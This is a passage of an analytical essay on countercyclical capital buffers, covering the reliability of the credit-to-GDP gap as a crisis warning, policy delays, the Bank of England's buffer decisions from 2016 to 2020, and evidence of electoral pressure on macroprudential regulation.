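The high estimates equal about 8 or 9 percent of the main kinds of new bank lending at the time. The last quarter of 2001 was the bottom of a recession. Bank lending stayed flat in 2002 after inflation, but at the high estimate it would have shrunk, much as it did after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09. Interest rates on loans would probably have risen very little.

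The $141 billion figure depends on a large increase, a safety margin on top, and an authority willing to tighten in a recession. Edge and Meisenzahl accepted that regulators using judgement would be less likely to tighten then, but pointed out that an authority worried about a build-up of risk might still want banks to have more capital before things got worse. When they repeated the exercise using an estimate of the economy's full-capacity output instead of actual GDP, the results barely changed, so falling output alone did not explain the false signals. They did not try to estimate the buffer's benefits, so their figures cannot show whether it would have been worth having.

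### Judging the gap by the crises that followed

Calling the 2003 signal false assumes that the final estimate is correct, which is doubtful. The final trend for 2003 used data up to 2010, so it absorbed much of the mortgage boom, which raised the trend and made the 2003 gap look smaller. A banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, about four years after the signal. On the Basel Committee's figures, the US gap averaged about 9 points in the year to mid-2003 and stayed high until the crisis. An authority that started building a buffer in 2003 would have been early, but not clearly wrong.

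Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) argue in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* that the gap needs to be high before banking crises and low at other times, when calculated only from data available then. It doesn't need to match later views of the right amount of credit, because the buffer is meant to protect banks, not to set a target for borrowing.

When it designed the guide, the Basel Committee calculated the gap before 24 past crises. These are ten of them, with averages over the year in question:

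| Crisis | Gap in the third year before (points) | Gap in the year before (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2008 | 37.6 | 53.2 |
| Mexico, 1994 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| Finland, 1991 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| United States, 2007 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| United Kingdom, 2007 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| Japan, 1992 | 11.8 | 2.5 |
| France, 1994 | 5.8 | −0.5 |
| South Africa, 1989 | −1.8 | 1.5 |
| Switzerland, 2007 | −4.8 | 1.2 |
| Germany, 2007 | −7.4 | −11.2 |

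In 18 of the 24 cases, the gap averaged more than 2 points in the third year before the crisis, which is above the level at which the guide starts to rise. The 18 included all nine crises that the Committee classed as very severe. The gap did worst where banks got into trouble through their business abroad, as in Germany and Switzerland, because it measures only what a country's own households and firms owe. It also gave false alarms, for example in Germany in the late 1990s, when the guide would have indicated extra capital, although the Committee noted that German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards without a full crisis.

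Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared the gap with five other indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. They scored each indicator by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it is higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quarter with no crisis ahead. An indicator with no information scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Two to five years before a crisis, the gap was the best single indicator of the six. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments did better. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also tested the two-sided gap, which Edge and Meisenzahl had treated as the truth but which an authority could use only if it knew the future. It gave worse warnings than the ordinary one-sided gap, except in the last year before a crisis.

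*Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011), an earlier paper by the same group, tested each indicator at the threshold where it worked best. With a threshold of 10 points, the credit gap picked up 67 percent of crises and gave false alarms in about 11 percent of the quarters with no crisis ahead. House prices measured against their trend picked up 77 percent of crises but gave false alarms in about 25 percent of those quarters. Credit spreads picked up 75 percent of crises but gave false alarms in nearly 60 percent of those quarters, which makes them close to useless as a warning.

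The credit-to-GDP gap is less reliable in emerging economies. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis extended their data to 53 countries and found that the gap still predicted crises better than chance in the poorer group, but only slightly better more than three years ahead. That group had ten crises at most, so the estimate is rough. The gap is also less reliable when the data series is short. In simulations, starting the series five years later could still change the gap by about 4 points a decade on. A sudden 10-point jump in the credit-to-GDP ratio, such as Japan's in 1998 after a change of statistical method, affects the trend for more than twenty years.

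British data give much the same result as the cross-country work. In *The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy*, Giese, Andersen and colleagues studied three periods of banking trouble: the failures of lightly regulated lenders in 1973–75, the small banks' crisis of 1990–94, and the crisis that began in 2007. The gap rose far enough before each one to warrant a capital buffer.

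They also checked both parts of Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism. Corrections to the British figures after 2004 changed the ratio a good deal but the gap less, because a correction that raises the ratio for several years also raises the trend. The choice between the one-sided and two-sided filters made a large difference, as it had in America. But the one-sided gap gave an earlier and more useful warning in the booms of the late 1980s and mid-2000s, because its trend lagged behind the data and fast-growing credit rose above it sooner.

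Three episodes are a very small sample, and Giese and colleagues themselves said that past success did not guarantee future success. They wanted authorities to look also at the level of debt, who was borrowing, and lending between financial firms, which had grown quickly before 2007 and is excluded from the standard gap.

### Revisions that continue for years

Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, found that estimates of the gap often don't settle after a few years of later data, although Edge and Meisenzahl's account suggests they should. For 43 countries, she recorded every value that each quarter's estimate took as new data came in. In 37 percent of cases, the estimate later changed sign. When a revision changed the suggested buffer, the average change was 0.73 percent of risk-weighted assets, which would be about €2.9 billion for the bank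 in the earlier example.

The estimate for Britain at the end of 1995 began at about −4 points, rose to about +1, and then drifted back towards −4 over the next two decades. Comparing only the first and last values would make it look very reliable. The early estimates were high enough to justify a buffer in Belgium from the mid-1990s to 2005 and in Brazil from 2008 until about 2017. Later estimates for the same years put credit well below trend in both countries.

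Quast traced this to the stiffness of the trend. At λ = 400,000 the filter draws something close to a straight line. That would be fine if credit always returned to such a line, but in most countries it behaves more like a random walk, in which each change persists and the next one starts from the new level. Fitting a straight line to a random walk produces cycles that depend on how much data one happens to have. (The scaling rule behind the 400,000 was meant for converting between quarterly and annual data, and the Committee used it to stretch the length of the cycle.)

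She tested this explanation on 5,000 artificial series for each of several kinds of data. For series that followed a straight line, revisions came to about 16 percent of a typical gap after three years and stayed there. For random walks, revisions reached 52 percent after three years and 88 percent by the end.

Quast's proposed replacement is the change in the ratio over the past two years, less its average. It hardly changes later because it doesn't depend on a trend that future data can move. It also had the opposite sign to the Basel gap only 17 percent of the time. Stability alone doesn't make an indicator useful to an authority, though, and Quast didn't claim that this one predicted crises better.

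*Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) showed that the Basel gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the ratio of credit to GDP over the past 16 quarters, although it is defined as the ratio's deviation from its long-run trend. In the Basel Committee's figures for Britain, the ratio rose by 15.5 points between the third quarters of 1999 and 2003, and by 31.4 points over the next four years, which is 15.9 points more. Between 2003 and 2007 the gap rose by almost the same amount, from −0.9 to 14.

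This helps to explain how the gap can be a poor estimate of excess credit but a fairly good warning of crises. Measuring how far debt is from a sustainable level requires knowledge that nobody has yet, but the gap can also be read as a measure of how fast debt has grown over the past four years, which is mostly a matter of record. Trouble tends to follow when debt has grown unusually fast, and an authority can see that growth without knowing where the trend will end up.

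Economists still disagree about whether to keep the filter. Drehmann and Yetman (2018) defended it for setting buffers. In *Measuring the Credit Gap*, Hamilton and Leff (2020) re-examined those findings and reached a different conclusion. They built on Hamilton's proposal to define the cycle as the part of a series that cannot be predicted from its values two or more years earlier.

### Predicting crises outside the data

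Nearly all of these results share a weakness, because the researchers already knew when the crises had happened. The Basel Committee chose its thresholds of 2 and 10 points so that the guide would have worked before past crises, including the American one of 2007. The guide's success on those crises is therefore unsurprising. Quast makes this point about the United States and cites European Central Bank work suggesting that the gap's record is less clear when economists use it to predict crises outside their original data.

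To test a model fairly, researchers fit it to data up to a certain year, fix the threshold, and only then compare its signals with what happened next. Hindsight can still affect the choice of variables, because a researcher who tests a model on 2008 already knows that household debt and house prices mattered then and will probably have included them.

Using more than one indicator seems to help. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accepted that combining indicators can work better than using the credit gap alone, for example by adding a similar gap for property prices. Other refinements have given less consistent results. Economists in Norway extended the credit series with five years of forecasts before calculating the trend, and the resulting gap gave good warnings there. Another researcher found that the same step made the gap perform worse, especially in strong credit booms.

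Machine learning models can search dozens of indicators for patterns that no single threshold would catch, such as fast credit growth that is dangerous only when banks also depend on short-term funding. But they have few crises to learn from. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis noted that most individual countries had two or fewer in their data, and many countries had theirs at the same time in 2007–08. Thirty years of quarterly figures for 26 countries come to more than 3,000 observations, but they cover a few dozen separate crises at most. A flexible model can easily fit coincidences in so few cases, so its success on the data it learned from is weaker evidence than the same success by a simple rule. Its results on later crises in other countries should count for much more.

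### What a warning is worth

Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when crises are rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of a crisis within the next few years is 10 percent, that the indicator gives a signal before 80 percent of crises, and that it also gives one in 25 percent of the cases when no crisis follows. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
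|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis follows | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No crisis follows | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

Of the 305 signals, 80 come before a crisis, so an authority that acts on every signal will be wrong almost three times out of four. The signals are still very informative, because the chance of a crisis is 26 percent after a signal and only about 3 percent without one.

Whether it should act depends on what the two outcomes are worth. Let B be the net benefit of having tightened when a crisis does come, and C the cost of having tightened for nothing. Acting on a signal pays if

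80 × B > 225 × C

or if B is more than about 2.8 times C. (Posen's break-even ratios counted the cost of tightening in every case, including the successful ones. On that basis the figure here would be 3.8.)

The 10 percent is a reasonable assumption for a country that has a crisis every 20 to 25 years, if the authority looks two or three years ahead, but the result is sensitive to it. At 5 percent, a signal would mean only a 14 percent chance of a crisis, and the benefit would have to be about 5.9 times the cost. The result also depends on the threshold. With the hit rate and false-alarm rate that Drehmann and colleagues found for a gap of 10 points, and the same 10 percent assumption, a signal would mean a 41 percent chance of a crisis. The benefit would then need to be only 1.4 times the cost, but the authority would get no warning of a third of all crises.

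Sceptics who say authorities "cannot know" whether a boom is dangerous may mean that the indicators contain no information, or that authorities cannot be confident about any particular boom. The evidence from 26 countries is against the first claim. The second is correct, and better statistics won't change that soon, because much of the error comes from events that haven't happened yet. But the sceptics' conclusion that authorities should not act depends on the first claim. If the indicators are informative but have a large error, authorities still have to weigh the drawbacks of acting against the risks of waiting, and people buy insurance against events much less likely than one in four.

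Comparing the costs and benefits often seems to favour raising bank capital requirements when the signal appears. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite estimates that one more percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If an unnecessary increase costs 0.2 percent of GDP, the illustrative signal is worth following only if the net benefit in a real crisis is above roughly 0.56 percent of GDP. Serious banking crises usually cost far more than that, although an extra point of capital would prevent only part of the damage.

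The false signals that Edge and Meisenzahl identify suggest that the size of the response matters as much as the decision to respond. In late 2001, raising capital requirements by 2 percentage points would have reduced lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion, while raising them by half a point would have reduced it by between $4 billion and $27 billion. The smaller increase is a quarter of the size, but even on the high estimates it reduces lending by less than a fifth as much, because more banks already hold enough capital to meet it.

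## Whether action comes too late

An authority can correctly identify a dangerous boom and still act too late. Even if the credit-to-GDP gap never gave a false reading, statisticians would need time to collect the figures, the authority would need time to accept them, and banks would need time to build up capital. Critics who make this argument can accept that authorities sometimes recognise dangerous booms, but they must show that these steps together take longer than the boom has left to run.

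### Adding up the delays

Five delays follow one another.

1. **Data.** Figures on credit and output come out months after the period they describe. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meeting 23 March 2016* (2016) gives total credit growth only up to the third quarter of 2015, which had ended almost six months earlier. The committee's figure for household debt was about three months old.
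2. **Recognition.** The authority has to decide that the figures mean something. Kohn (2008), in *Monetary Policy and Asset Prices Revisited*, recalled that one set of Federal Reserve models found American houses significantly overvalued as early as the start of 2004, while another set could still justify the prices in December 2005.
3. **Decision.** The British committee sets its rate once a quarter, so members who are almost persuaded at one meeting normally wait three months for the next.
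4. **Notice.** Banks then get the usual twelve months to prepare.
5. **Effect.** Banks have the extra capital by the day the rate comes into force, if not before. If the authority also wants them to lend less, that may take longer.

The table adds up these delays in months. The data and notice periods match British practice, and the slow case for recognition matches the Federal Reserve's two years of disagreement. The other figures are assumptions.

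| Delay | Quick case | Running total | Slow case | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Recognition | 6 | 9 | 24 | 30 |
| Decision | 3 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Notice | 12 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| Effect | 0 | 24 | 12 | 60 |

A quick authority has the capital in place two years after the boom begins, while a slow one takes four years and sees an effect on lending after five. Half of the difference comes from how long each takes to recognize the boom.

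### Kohn's argument about late tightening

In a November 2008 speech, Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, revisited his argument from two years earlier that a central bank should raise interest rates against a bubble only if it could spot the bubble in time, if higher rates would restrain the speculation, and if the gain was large enough. The financial crisis changed his mind most about the gain, because he had badly underestimated the damage a housing collapse could do. It also made him a little more hopeful that policymakers could recognise a serious bubble before it burst, but he still doubted that they could do so early enough.

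Higher interest rates take time to slow an economy. If the central bank spots a bubble near its end, the slowdown arrives just as the bubble bursts by itself, and it makes the recession worse. Kohn thought that even if the Federal Reserve had been certain that there was a housing bubble and that higher rates would restrain it, it would have had to act "at least a year and probably more" before the market peaked in 2006. At that point the Fed's own models still gave conflicting results. If it had moved much earlier, in mid-2003, it would have been raising rates while unemployment was still rising.

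This argument is convincing for interest rates but applies only partly to bank capital. It assumes that the authority can't undo what it has done. A central bank can cut rates again, but the earlier rise will still have effects. An authority that has announced a higher CCyB can cancel it the day trouble starts, and banks keep any capital they have added in the meantime. Some harm may remain, since banks can also prepare for a higher requirement by lending less. The deadline is also later, because capital has to be in place when banks take their losses, and the American banking crisis began about a year after house prices peaked. Kohn himself preferred regulation to interest rates for this purpose, and he later sat on the British committee that raised the CCyB in March 2016.

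But building a large enough buffer requires an even earlier start. According to Bank of England analysis cited by the Basel Committee, British banks would have needed a CCyB of between 3.5 and 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. A cautious authority that raised the rate by half a percentage point every six months would need seven steps to reach 3.5 percent. The last decision would come three years after the first, and the notice period would add another year. To finish by the summer of 2007, the authority would have had to start in the summer of 2003, when Britain's credit-to-GDP gap was still slightly below zero. If it had started later, it would have needed much larger steps.

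### Danielsson's argument about perceived risk

Danielsson, Macrae and colleagues (2016), in *Why macropru can end up being procyclical*, distinguish perceived risk, which standard measures capture, from actual risk, which nobody can observe directly. They argue that the two usually move in opposite directions, because calm markets encourage investors to take more risk. The European Central Bank's composite indicator of systemic stress, which draws on market data, averaged 11 percent from 1999 to 2006 and 54 percent in 2008 and 2009. By the time it rose, it was too late to prevent the decisions that led to the crisis.

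An authority that relies on lagging indicators tightens late, and its own delays hold it back further. It may then restrict credit when credit is already scarce, which makes the policy procyclical. Critics cite Japan in 2007, when the authorities issued guidance restricting bank lending to property developers just as foreign lenders were leaving the market. A severe credit crunch followed.

They add that banks that know the authority reacts slowly can anticipate a restriction and will hurry to lend before it takes effect. A year's notice seems to encourage this. Something similar happened in Britain in early 2016, when the number of mortgages to landlords rose by 6 percent in one month, ahead of a planned tax rise on their purchases. But the incentive depends on how much the measure costs. The Bank of England's *The Financial Policy Committee's approach to setting the countercyclical capital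 buffer* (2016) estimated that a 1 percent CCyB, introduced gradually, would raise the interest margin on bank loans by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Few borrowers would rush to avoid that, but a strict limit on mortgage size would give them much more reason to hurry.

The point about perceived risk applies most to indicators built on market prices, and the credit-to-GDP gap is not one of them. Authorities also seem to have learned to distrust calm markets. Aikman, Bridges and colleagues studied 15 advanced economies from 2012 to 2019 in *Is a macroprudential reaction function emerging and is it sensible?* and found that countries were more likely to raise the CCyB after share prices had been unusually steady. This may have been an overreaction, since low volatility did not strongly predict severe downturns three years ahead in the same study, but it is the opposite of what Danielsson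 and his co-authors feared. Their point about delay still holds, because credit statistics also arrive late.

### How long booms last

Both arguments assume that little of a boom is left by the time an authority can recognise it and act. This is often true of share-price booms. Most of those in Posen's data lasted two years or less, so even the quick authority in the table would have its capital in place only as they ended.

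Credit booms tend to last longer. Aikman and colleagues remark that most financial risks build slowly, so the exact timing of a measure might not matter. They do not test this, but it fits the American figures, which show that the credit gap was already high four years before the crisis of 2007. The quick authority has the capital in place two years into a boom, which is six years before the end of an eight-year boom and one year before the end of a three-year boom. The slow authority takes four years, so it still has four years to spare in the eight-year boom but is a year late in the three-year one.

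In a long boom, action can therefore still come in time after a delay of a year or two, provided that recognition doesn't take two years by itself. An authority that acted on the first high reading would recognise a boom sooner, but it would also have acted on the false American signals of 2001 and 2003. The British committee's answer was to start early and move in small steps, so that a mistake would do little harm. Banque de France's *Activation of countercyclical capital buffers in Europe* (2023) provides some evidence that early action does little harm, reporting that countries that raised the buffer suffered no negative effects.

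### The British buffer from 2016 to 2020

In March 2016 the British committee raised the CCyB from zero to 0.5 percent, effective 29 March 2017. The buffer guide was still at zero. Credit would have had to grow by about 9 percent a year for three years to close the gap, but most members thought the trend gave too much weight to the boom before 2008. Some wanted to go straight to 0.75 percent, arguing that because of the delays, any protection the committee left out now would be missing for some time. They settled for 0.5 percent on the understanding that it was a step towards 1 percent.

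At the same meeting, the committee called the coming referendum on EU membership the most significant near-term domestic risk. The rise it had chosen would not take effect until nine months after the vote. The country voted to leave on 23 June, and on 1 July the committee cut the rate back to zero. The Bank of England calculated that the cut reduced banks' required buffers by £5.7 billion and let them lend up to £150 billion more.

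But the 0.5 percent rate had never come into force. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2016) explains that, to give banks relief straight away, the committee recommended that their supervisor reduce the older buffers it had set for each bank by an equivalent amount. The CCyB had been due to replace part of those buffers. Without them, the committee could only have cancelled a planned increase.

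The committee tried again in June 2017. The accounting firm Mazars, in *FPC's Announcement on the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2017), called the rise to 0.5 percent unexpected and reported that the committee was worried about consumer credit growing much faster than incomes. The new rate was due to come into force on 27 June 2018. Yet consumer credit had already grown by 9 percent in the year to January 2016, and the committee had discussed it that March. The gap between January 2016 and the date the buffer was due to bind was about 29 months, a little longer than the quick case in the table. The referendum explains part of the delay.

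By early 2020 the rate was 1 percent. The committee had decided in December 2019 that about 2 percent was right for normal conditions, and the rate was due to reach that level by December 2020. On 9 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the committee cut it to zero with immediate effect (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Summary and Record*, 2020). The cut freed £23 billion of capital, which the Bank said could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times banks' net lending to them in 2019. Like the £150 billion in 2016, this figure is a ceiling on what banks could lend, not a forecast. If the committee had made its December decision a year earlier, it would have had roughly twice as much capital to release.

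These episodes test Kohn's argument only in part, because neither shock was the end of a British credit boom. The first shows that an authority can withdraw a badly timed rise before it does much harm. Both also show a drawback of the notice period, since each shock arrived before a higher rate had taken effect.

### How quickly other countries acted

Norway and Sweden were the first to bring the full CCyB into force, in mid-2015, and Hong Kong followed in 2016. Aikman and colleagues counted 17 countries that had announced a rate above zero by October 2019. Nine of their 15 advanced economies had done so, at an average rate of about 1.5 percent. Use of the buffer did not spread quickly until 2018, and three countries announced rates in 2019 that were not due to take effect until 2020.

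Authorities may have started late without reacting slowly, because for years after the crisis there was little to react to. Aikman and colleagues measured the risk with "GDP-at-risk", an estimate of how bad growth over the next three years would be in the worst 5 percent of outcomes. It combines household and company borrowing with house prices and share-price volatility. Their 2021 presentation showed average risk returning to roughly normal by 2016. If the buffer began to spread in 2018, the typical authority took about two years to decide, with the notice period still to come. This is only a rough inference from averages, but it falls between the two cases in the table.

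Authorities did respond to risk, but unevenly. An unusually large rise in household credit (one standard deviation) roughly doubled the chance that a country would raise its CCyB in the following year. Risk was at or above its long-run average in 56 percent of cases just before a tightening of the CCyB or housing rules, compared with 38 percent of all cases. However, the risk indicators explained only about 30 percent of the variation in CCyB rates, and authorities did not react to the share of income that households spend on debt, which had been the best predictor of severe downturns. Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* found that European authorities followed neither the Basel guide nor the variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends.

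Relative to their risks, the United States, Germany and France had the lowest buffer rates, while Norway, Sweden and Denmark had the highest. Aikman and colleagues also listed cases where high risk was not followed by tightening, such as Canada in 2016 and 2017 and Australia in 2016. They warned that a country on the list may already have acted. Norway, for example, is listed for 2018 although it had one of the highest buffers in the sample. Some of the other cases may reflect inaction bias, the tendency to put off a measure whose costs are easier to see than its benefits.

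### Releasing the buffer

Most of the delays disappear when the authority wants to loosen. A cut needs no notice, and the authority doesn't have to wait for credit statistics because the trouble is visible in the markets or on the news. In the eight days after the 2016 referendum, the pound fell by 9 percent and British bank shares by 20 percent on average. The indicators that Danielsson and his co-authors criticised jump only when a crisis arrives, so they don't help an authority decide when to build a buffer, but they can help it decide when to release one.

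Some critics doubted that authorities would be willing to loosen policy. They pointed out that regulators raised capital standards during the slump after 2008, and that after any crisis some people will say banks have already lent too much. Bergant and Forbes found, however, that authorities used macroprudential tools countercyclically during the pandemic. But banks had not caused that crisis, and releasing capital would be harder to defend after one they had caused.

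An authority can also release a buffer too soon. The British committee cut its rate in July 2016 because it thought some of the risks from the referendum had begun to materialise, but a year later it was worried about fast credit growth again. A 0.5 percent buffer would have been in force from March 2017, but because of the cut banks had none until June 2018. A cut takes effect within a day, while reversing it takes at least a year. After the release of March 2020, the committee promised to keep the rate at zero for at least twelve months, so no increase could be expected to take effect before March 2022. The 2 percent rate it had planned for December 2020 came into force in July 2023.

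## Political pressure and capture by the industry

An authority can recognise a dangerous boom with time to spare and still decide to wait. Critics who make this objection don't need to say anything about filters or delays. They argue that a boom gives the people who control the tools, and everyone who can lean on them, good reasons not to use them:

1. Tightening in a boom has immediate costs, and the people who bear them know it.
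2. The benefit is a later crisis that is milder or never comes, and nobody can see a crisis that didn't happen.
3. Officials answer, directly or through politicians, to people who notice the costs and not the benefit.
4. So officials will tighten too little and too late.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, because it depends on who makes the decision and whose anger they fear, and both vary widely between countries.

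### Why waiting is tempting

Suppose an authority tightens a loan-to-income limit. A bank turns down a couple who would have got a mortgage last month, and it tells them why. Builders sell fewer houses and banks earn less. If house prices crash three years later, some households will keep their homes because the limit stopped them from borrowing more, but they won't know it. If prices don't crash, the limit will look like a mistake, even if it prevented the crash.

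Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, quotes Donald Kohn's remark that calls for more capital in good times are "not going to win any political popularity contests". Kohn expected banks to deny the risk and point to their healthy profits. Müller also cites a study of American counties by Antoniades and Calomiris, who found that voters punished incumbent presidential candidates when mortgage credit contracted but did not reward them when it boomed. A crash contracts credit far more than a mortgage limit does, so a politician who expected to be in office when the crash came would have good reason to tighten. But the crash may not come until after the next election, and voters would feel the limit before then.

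The result is inaction bias. In *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer*, Edge and Liang (2020) describe a similar problem, policy inertia, in which authorities are less willing to act early when future risks are uncertain. They expect this inertia to be worse for mortgage limits than for bank capital.

In the earlier example, where the warning signal was right about one time in four, tightening was worthwhile if its benefit in a real crisis was at least 2.8 times the cost of a false alarm. A policymaker who gives that benefit only a quarter of its true weight, because it will come under a successor or because nobody will credit them for it, would tighten only if it were at least about 11 times the cost. This bias would lead them to reject worthwhile measures whose benefit is between 2.8 and about 11 times the cost.

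Time inconsistency arises when an authority makes a good plan and later has reason to drop it, whereas inaction bias can affect an authority that never had a plan. Suppose tightening brings a loss of 1 and an expected gain of 2, and a government counts anything after the next election at 40 percent of its value. Shortly before an election, it plans to tighten during the next parliament if credit grows too fast. The loss and the gain would both come after the election, so they count as 0.4 and 0.8, and the plan looks worthwhile. The government wins, and the boom arrives. The loss now counts in full, as 1, while the gain would come after another election and still counts as only 0.8. The government puts off tightening, and it can sincerely promise to tighten in the following parliament.

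Lenders who expect this will ignore the plan from the start and lend as if nobody is going to tighten, which makes the boom bigger.

### Governments, banks and the fear of blame

Governments can weaken macroprudential policy without pressuring regulators directly. Müller mentions that Germany's parliament blocked limits on lending relative to income eight weeks before the 2017 election. Before Ireland's 2007 election, at the height of its housing boom, the government promised to cut the tax that first-time buyers paid on their homes. Such a tax cut can undo much of what a mortgage limit achieves.

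Regulators can also be captured by the industry, meaning that their decisions come to favour the firms they regulate. This can happen without bribes. Regulators rely on banks for much of their information, some of them used to work for banks or hope to, and over time they may come to see things as bankers do. According to the commentary that the Cato Institute republished, macroprudential theory naively assumes that regulators are safe from both capture and changes in the political climate.

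Officials may also hesitate to tighten even when nobody is pressing them. Tightening before a boom that turns out to be harmless is a visible mistake, whereas officials who wait along with everybody else can share the blame. But fear of blame can also make officials stricter. Edge and Liang describe a model by Groll, O'Halloran and McAllister in which financial agencies impose stricter rules than elected politicians would, because the agencies will take the blame for a crisis. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people will be able to tell afterwards whose job it was to act.

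These explanations make different predictions. If governments are the problem, authorities would tighten least just before elections, especially closely contested ones. If banks are the problem, authorities would tighten least where banks are powerful, whether or not there is an election. If officials are avoiding blame, they would tighten least where responsibility is spread over many agencies.

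### Politics as a source of the risk itself

In *The Fatal Flaw in Macroprudential Policy*, Danielsson and Macrae argue that politics causes many of the crises that macroprudential policy is meant to prevent. The worst financial collapses of the last century came with war or a change of political system, as in Germany in 1923 and China in 1949. They count the 1987 stock market crash as one of the few major episodes that came purely from behaviour within the markets, and it did little damage outside finance. Yet authorities get their powers and legitimacy from politicians, who ask them to look for financial and economic risks, not risks that politicians create.

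If the authorities leave politics out, they miss a major cause of crises, but if they include it, they will seem to be taking sides and may lose the reputation for impartiality on which their independence rests. The Bank of England warned during the 2016 referendum campaign that leaving the EU could have serious economic consequences, and politicians attacked it repeatedly afterwards.

The British case also shows that an authority can take political risk into account. The Financial Policy Committee had treated the referendum as a risk beforehand, and it cut the CCyB within two weeks of the vote. Bank capital absorbs losses whatever causes them, so an authority can prepare for a political shock without forecasting one or having an opinion about it. (Nor would any buffer have saved German savers in 1923, as Danielsson and Macrae accept.)

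Their argument is much stronger when a government's own policy feeds the boom. They cite Sebastian Mallaby's account of Alan Greenspan's career, in which the Federal Reserve knew about the risk from the volume of subprime mortgages but was largely unable to act because Congress wanted more people to own homes. Capital requirements do not solve that problem, because politicians who like the boom can object to them as well.

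### What happens before elections

Müller's study is the most direct test of government pressure. He compared changes in financial rules in the quarter just before each election with changes in other quarters, using data from 58 countries and 221 elections between 2000 and 2014. He controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes over time, and 18 economic and banking conditions such as credit growth.

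His main measure is an index of extra capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, mostly mortgages and consumer loans. The index rises when a country tightens and falls when it loosens. In an average quarter it rose by 0.011. The table shows how much lower the change was in the quarter before an election:

| Type of election | Estimated effect on the index |
|---|---|
| All elections | −0.029 |
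| Held at the regular time | −0.035 |
| Held at an irregular time | −0.014 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Close result | −0.053 |
| Comfortable result | −0.005 (not clearly different from zero) |

This is what one would expect if governments were pressuring regulators, since they gain most from doing so when the result is in doubt and have most time to do it when they know the election date. Müller had too few opinion polls, so he counted an election as close if the winner's margin was below the median. The effect was also more than twice as large during credit booms, when authorities are supposed to tighten.

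The effect came mainly from authorities not tightening. None of the tightenings in the main measure fell in the quarter before an election. But Müller counted only 51 changes to these requirements in the whole sample, and about 6 percent of the quarters in it came just before an election. If all 51 changes had been tightenings spread at random, about three would have fallen before elections, with a 3 or 4 percent chance of none. The headline result therefore depends on a few expected tightenings that did not happen. When Müller assigned elections to random dates a thousand times, however, fewer than 1 percent of the attempts gave as strong a result, and he found a similar pattern in two other databases of rule changes.

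He also overstates how much of the variation in policy elections explain, putting it at about 11 percent. The simplest version of his estimate is an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, and it applies only in fairly rare quarters, so elections explain well under 1 percent of the variation. They may still matter a good deal in the few quarters when an authority was about to tighten.

Müller's study supports the objection to mortgage limits much better than the objection to the CCyB. He found the clearest effects for loan-to-value limits and for capital requirements on mortgages and consumer credit. He found little effect for general capital requirements, the category that includes the CCyB, and his data end before any country brought the CCyB into force.

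Sever and Yücel (2022), in *The effects of elections on macroprudential policy*, studied 80 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found that authorities were more likely to loosen policy in the year before an election. The effect was stronger in countries with weaker institutions and in those that had used macroprudential policy less in the past. Müller found fewer tightenings before elections rather than more loosenings, perhaps because the two studies used different periods and tools. The studies must share many elections, so they do not independently confirm each other.

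Neither study found that authorities made up for this after the vote. Müller's estimates suggest that each election may leave the rules slightly looser permanently, rather than just delaying tightening by a few months. He urges caution about this result, and only some versions of his calculation support it, at a lenient threshold for statistical significance.

The timing of policy changes can show when authorities held back but not why. A regulator who gave in to a minister looks the same in the data as one who honestly thought a limit was unnecessary. A regulator might also hold off without being asked, because a new mortgage limit during a campaign would look partisan. Müller replies that general caution should make loosening rarer too, which he did not find, but this would have been hard to detect with so few changes to study. He has a better answer to the idea that regulators were waiting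 to learn what the next government would do, since the election effect was no larger when measures of policy uncertainty were high.

### The thinner evidence for capture

Müller also tested whether bank lobbying explains the pattern. He checked whether the effect was larger in countries with a few dominant banks, weak rules on political donations, former politicians on bank boards, or a central bank governor who had worked in finance. None of these factors made a clear difference, and he concluded that politicians were trying to please voters, not banks.

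This result doesn't show that regulators are free from capture by banks. The measures are crude, as Müller acknowledges. More importantly, he was explaining why the quarter before an election differs from other quarters. A captured regulator would be lenient all the time, and his method removes lasting differences between countries before estimating any effect. A country whose banks had kept requirements low for fifteen years could therefore show no effect.

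Other studies that Müller cites have found that special interests shape votes on financial laws in the US Congress and that lobbying affects the sale of failed banks. These findings make capture plausible, but they don't cover officials setting a buffer. In a boom, banks and governments also usually both want the rules left alone, so when an authority does leave them alone, an outsider can't tell which of the two influenced it.

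### Which authorities use the buffer

The usual remedy for political pressure is independence. Governments gave central banks control of interest rates so that ministers could not cut rates before elections. Müller found that interest rates followed the electoral cycle less closely in countries with more independent central banks, which suggests that this works. He found no such benefit for macroprudential tools. He suggests this is because mortgage limits create more obvious losers than interest rates do, governments can offset the limits with taxes and subsidies, and "financial stability" is a vague target.

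Personal ties seemed to matter more than legal independence. The effect of elections was stronger where the central bank governor had worked at the finance ministry. It disappeared in countries that had a financial stability committee with real powers. These committees usually include the central bank and the bank regulator, and often the finance ministry.

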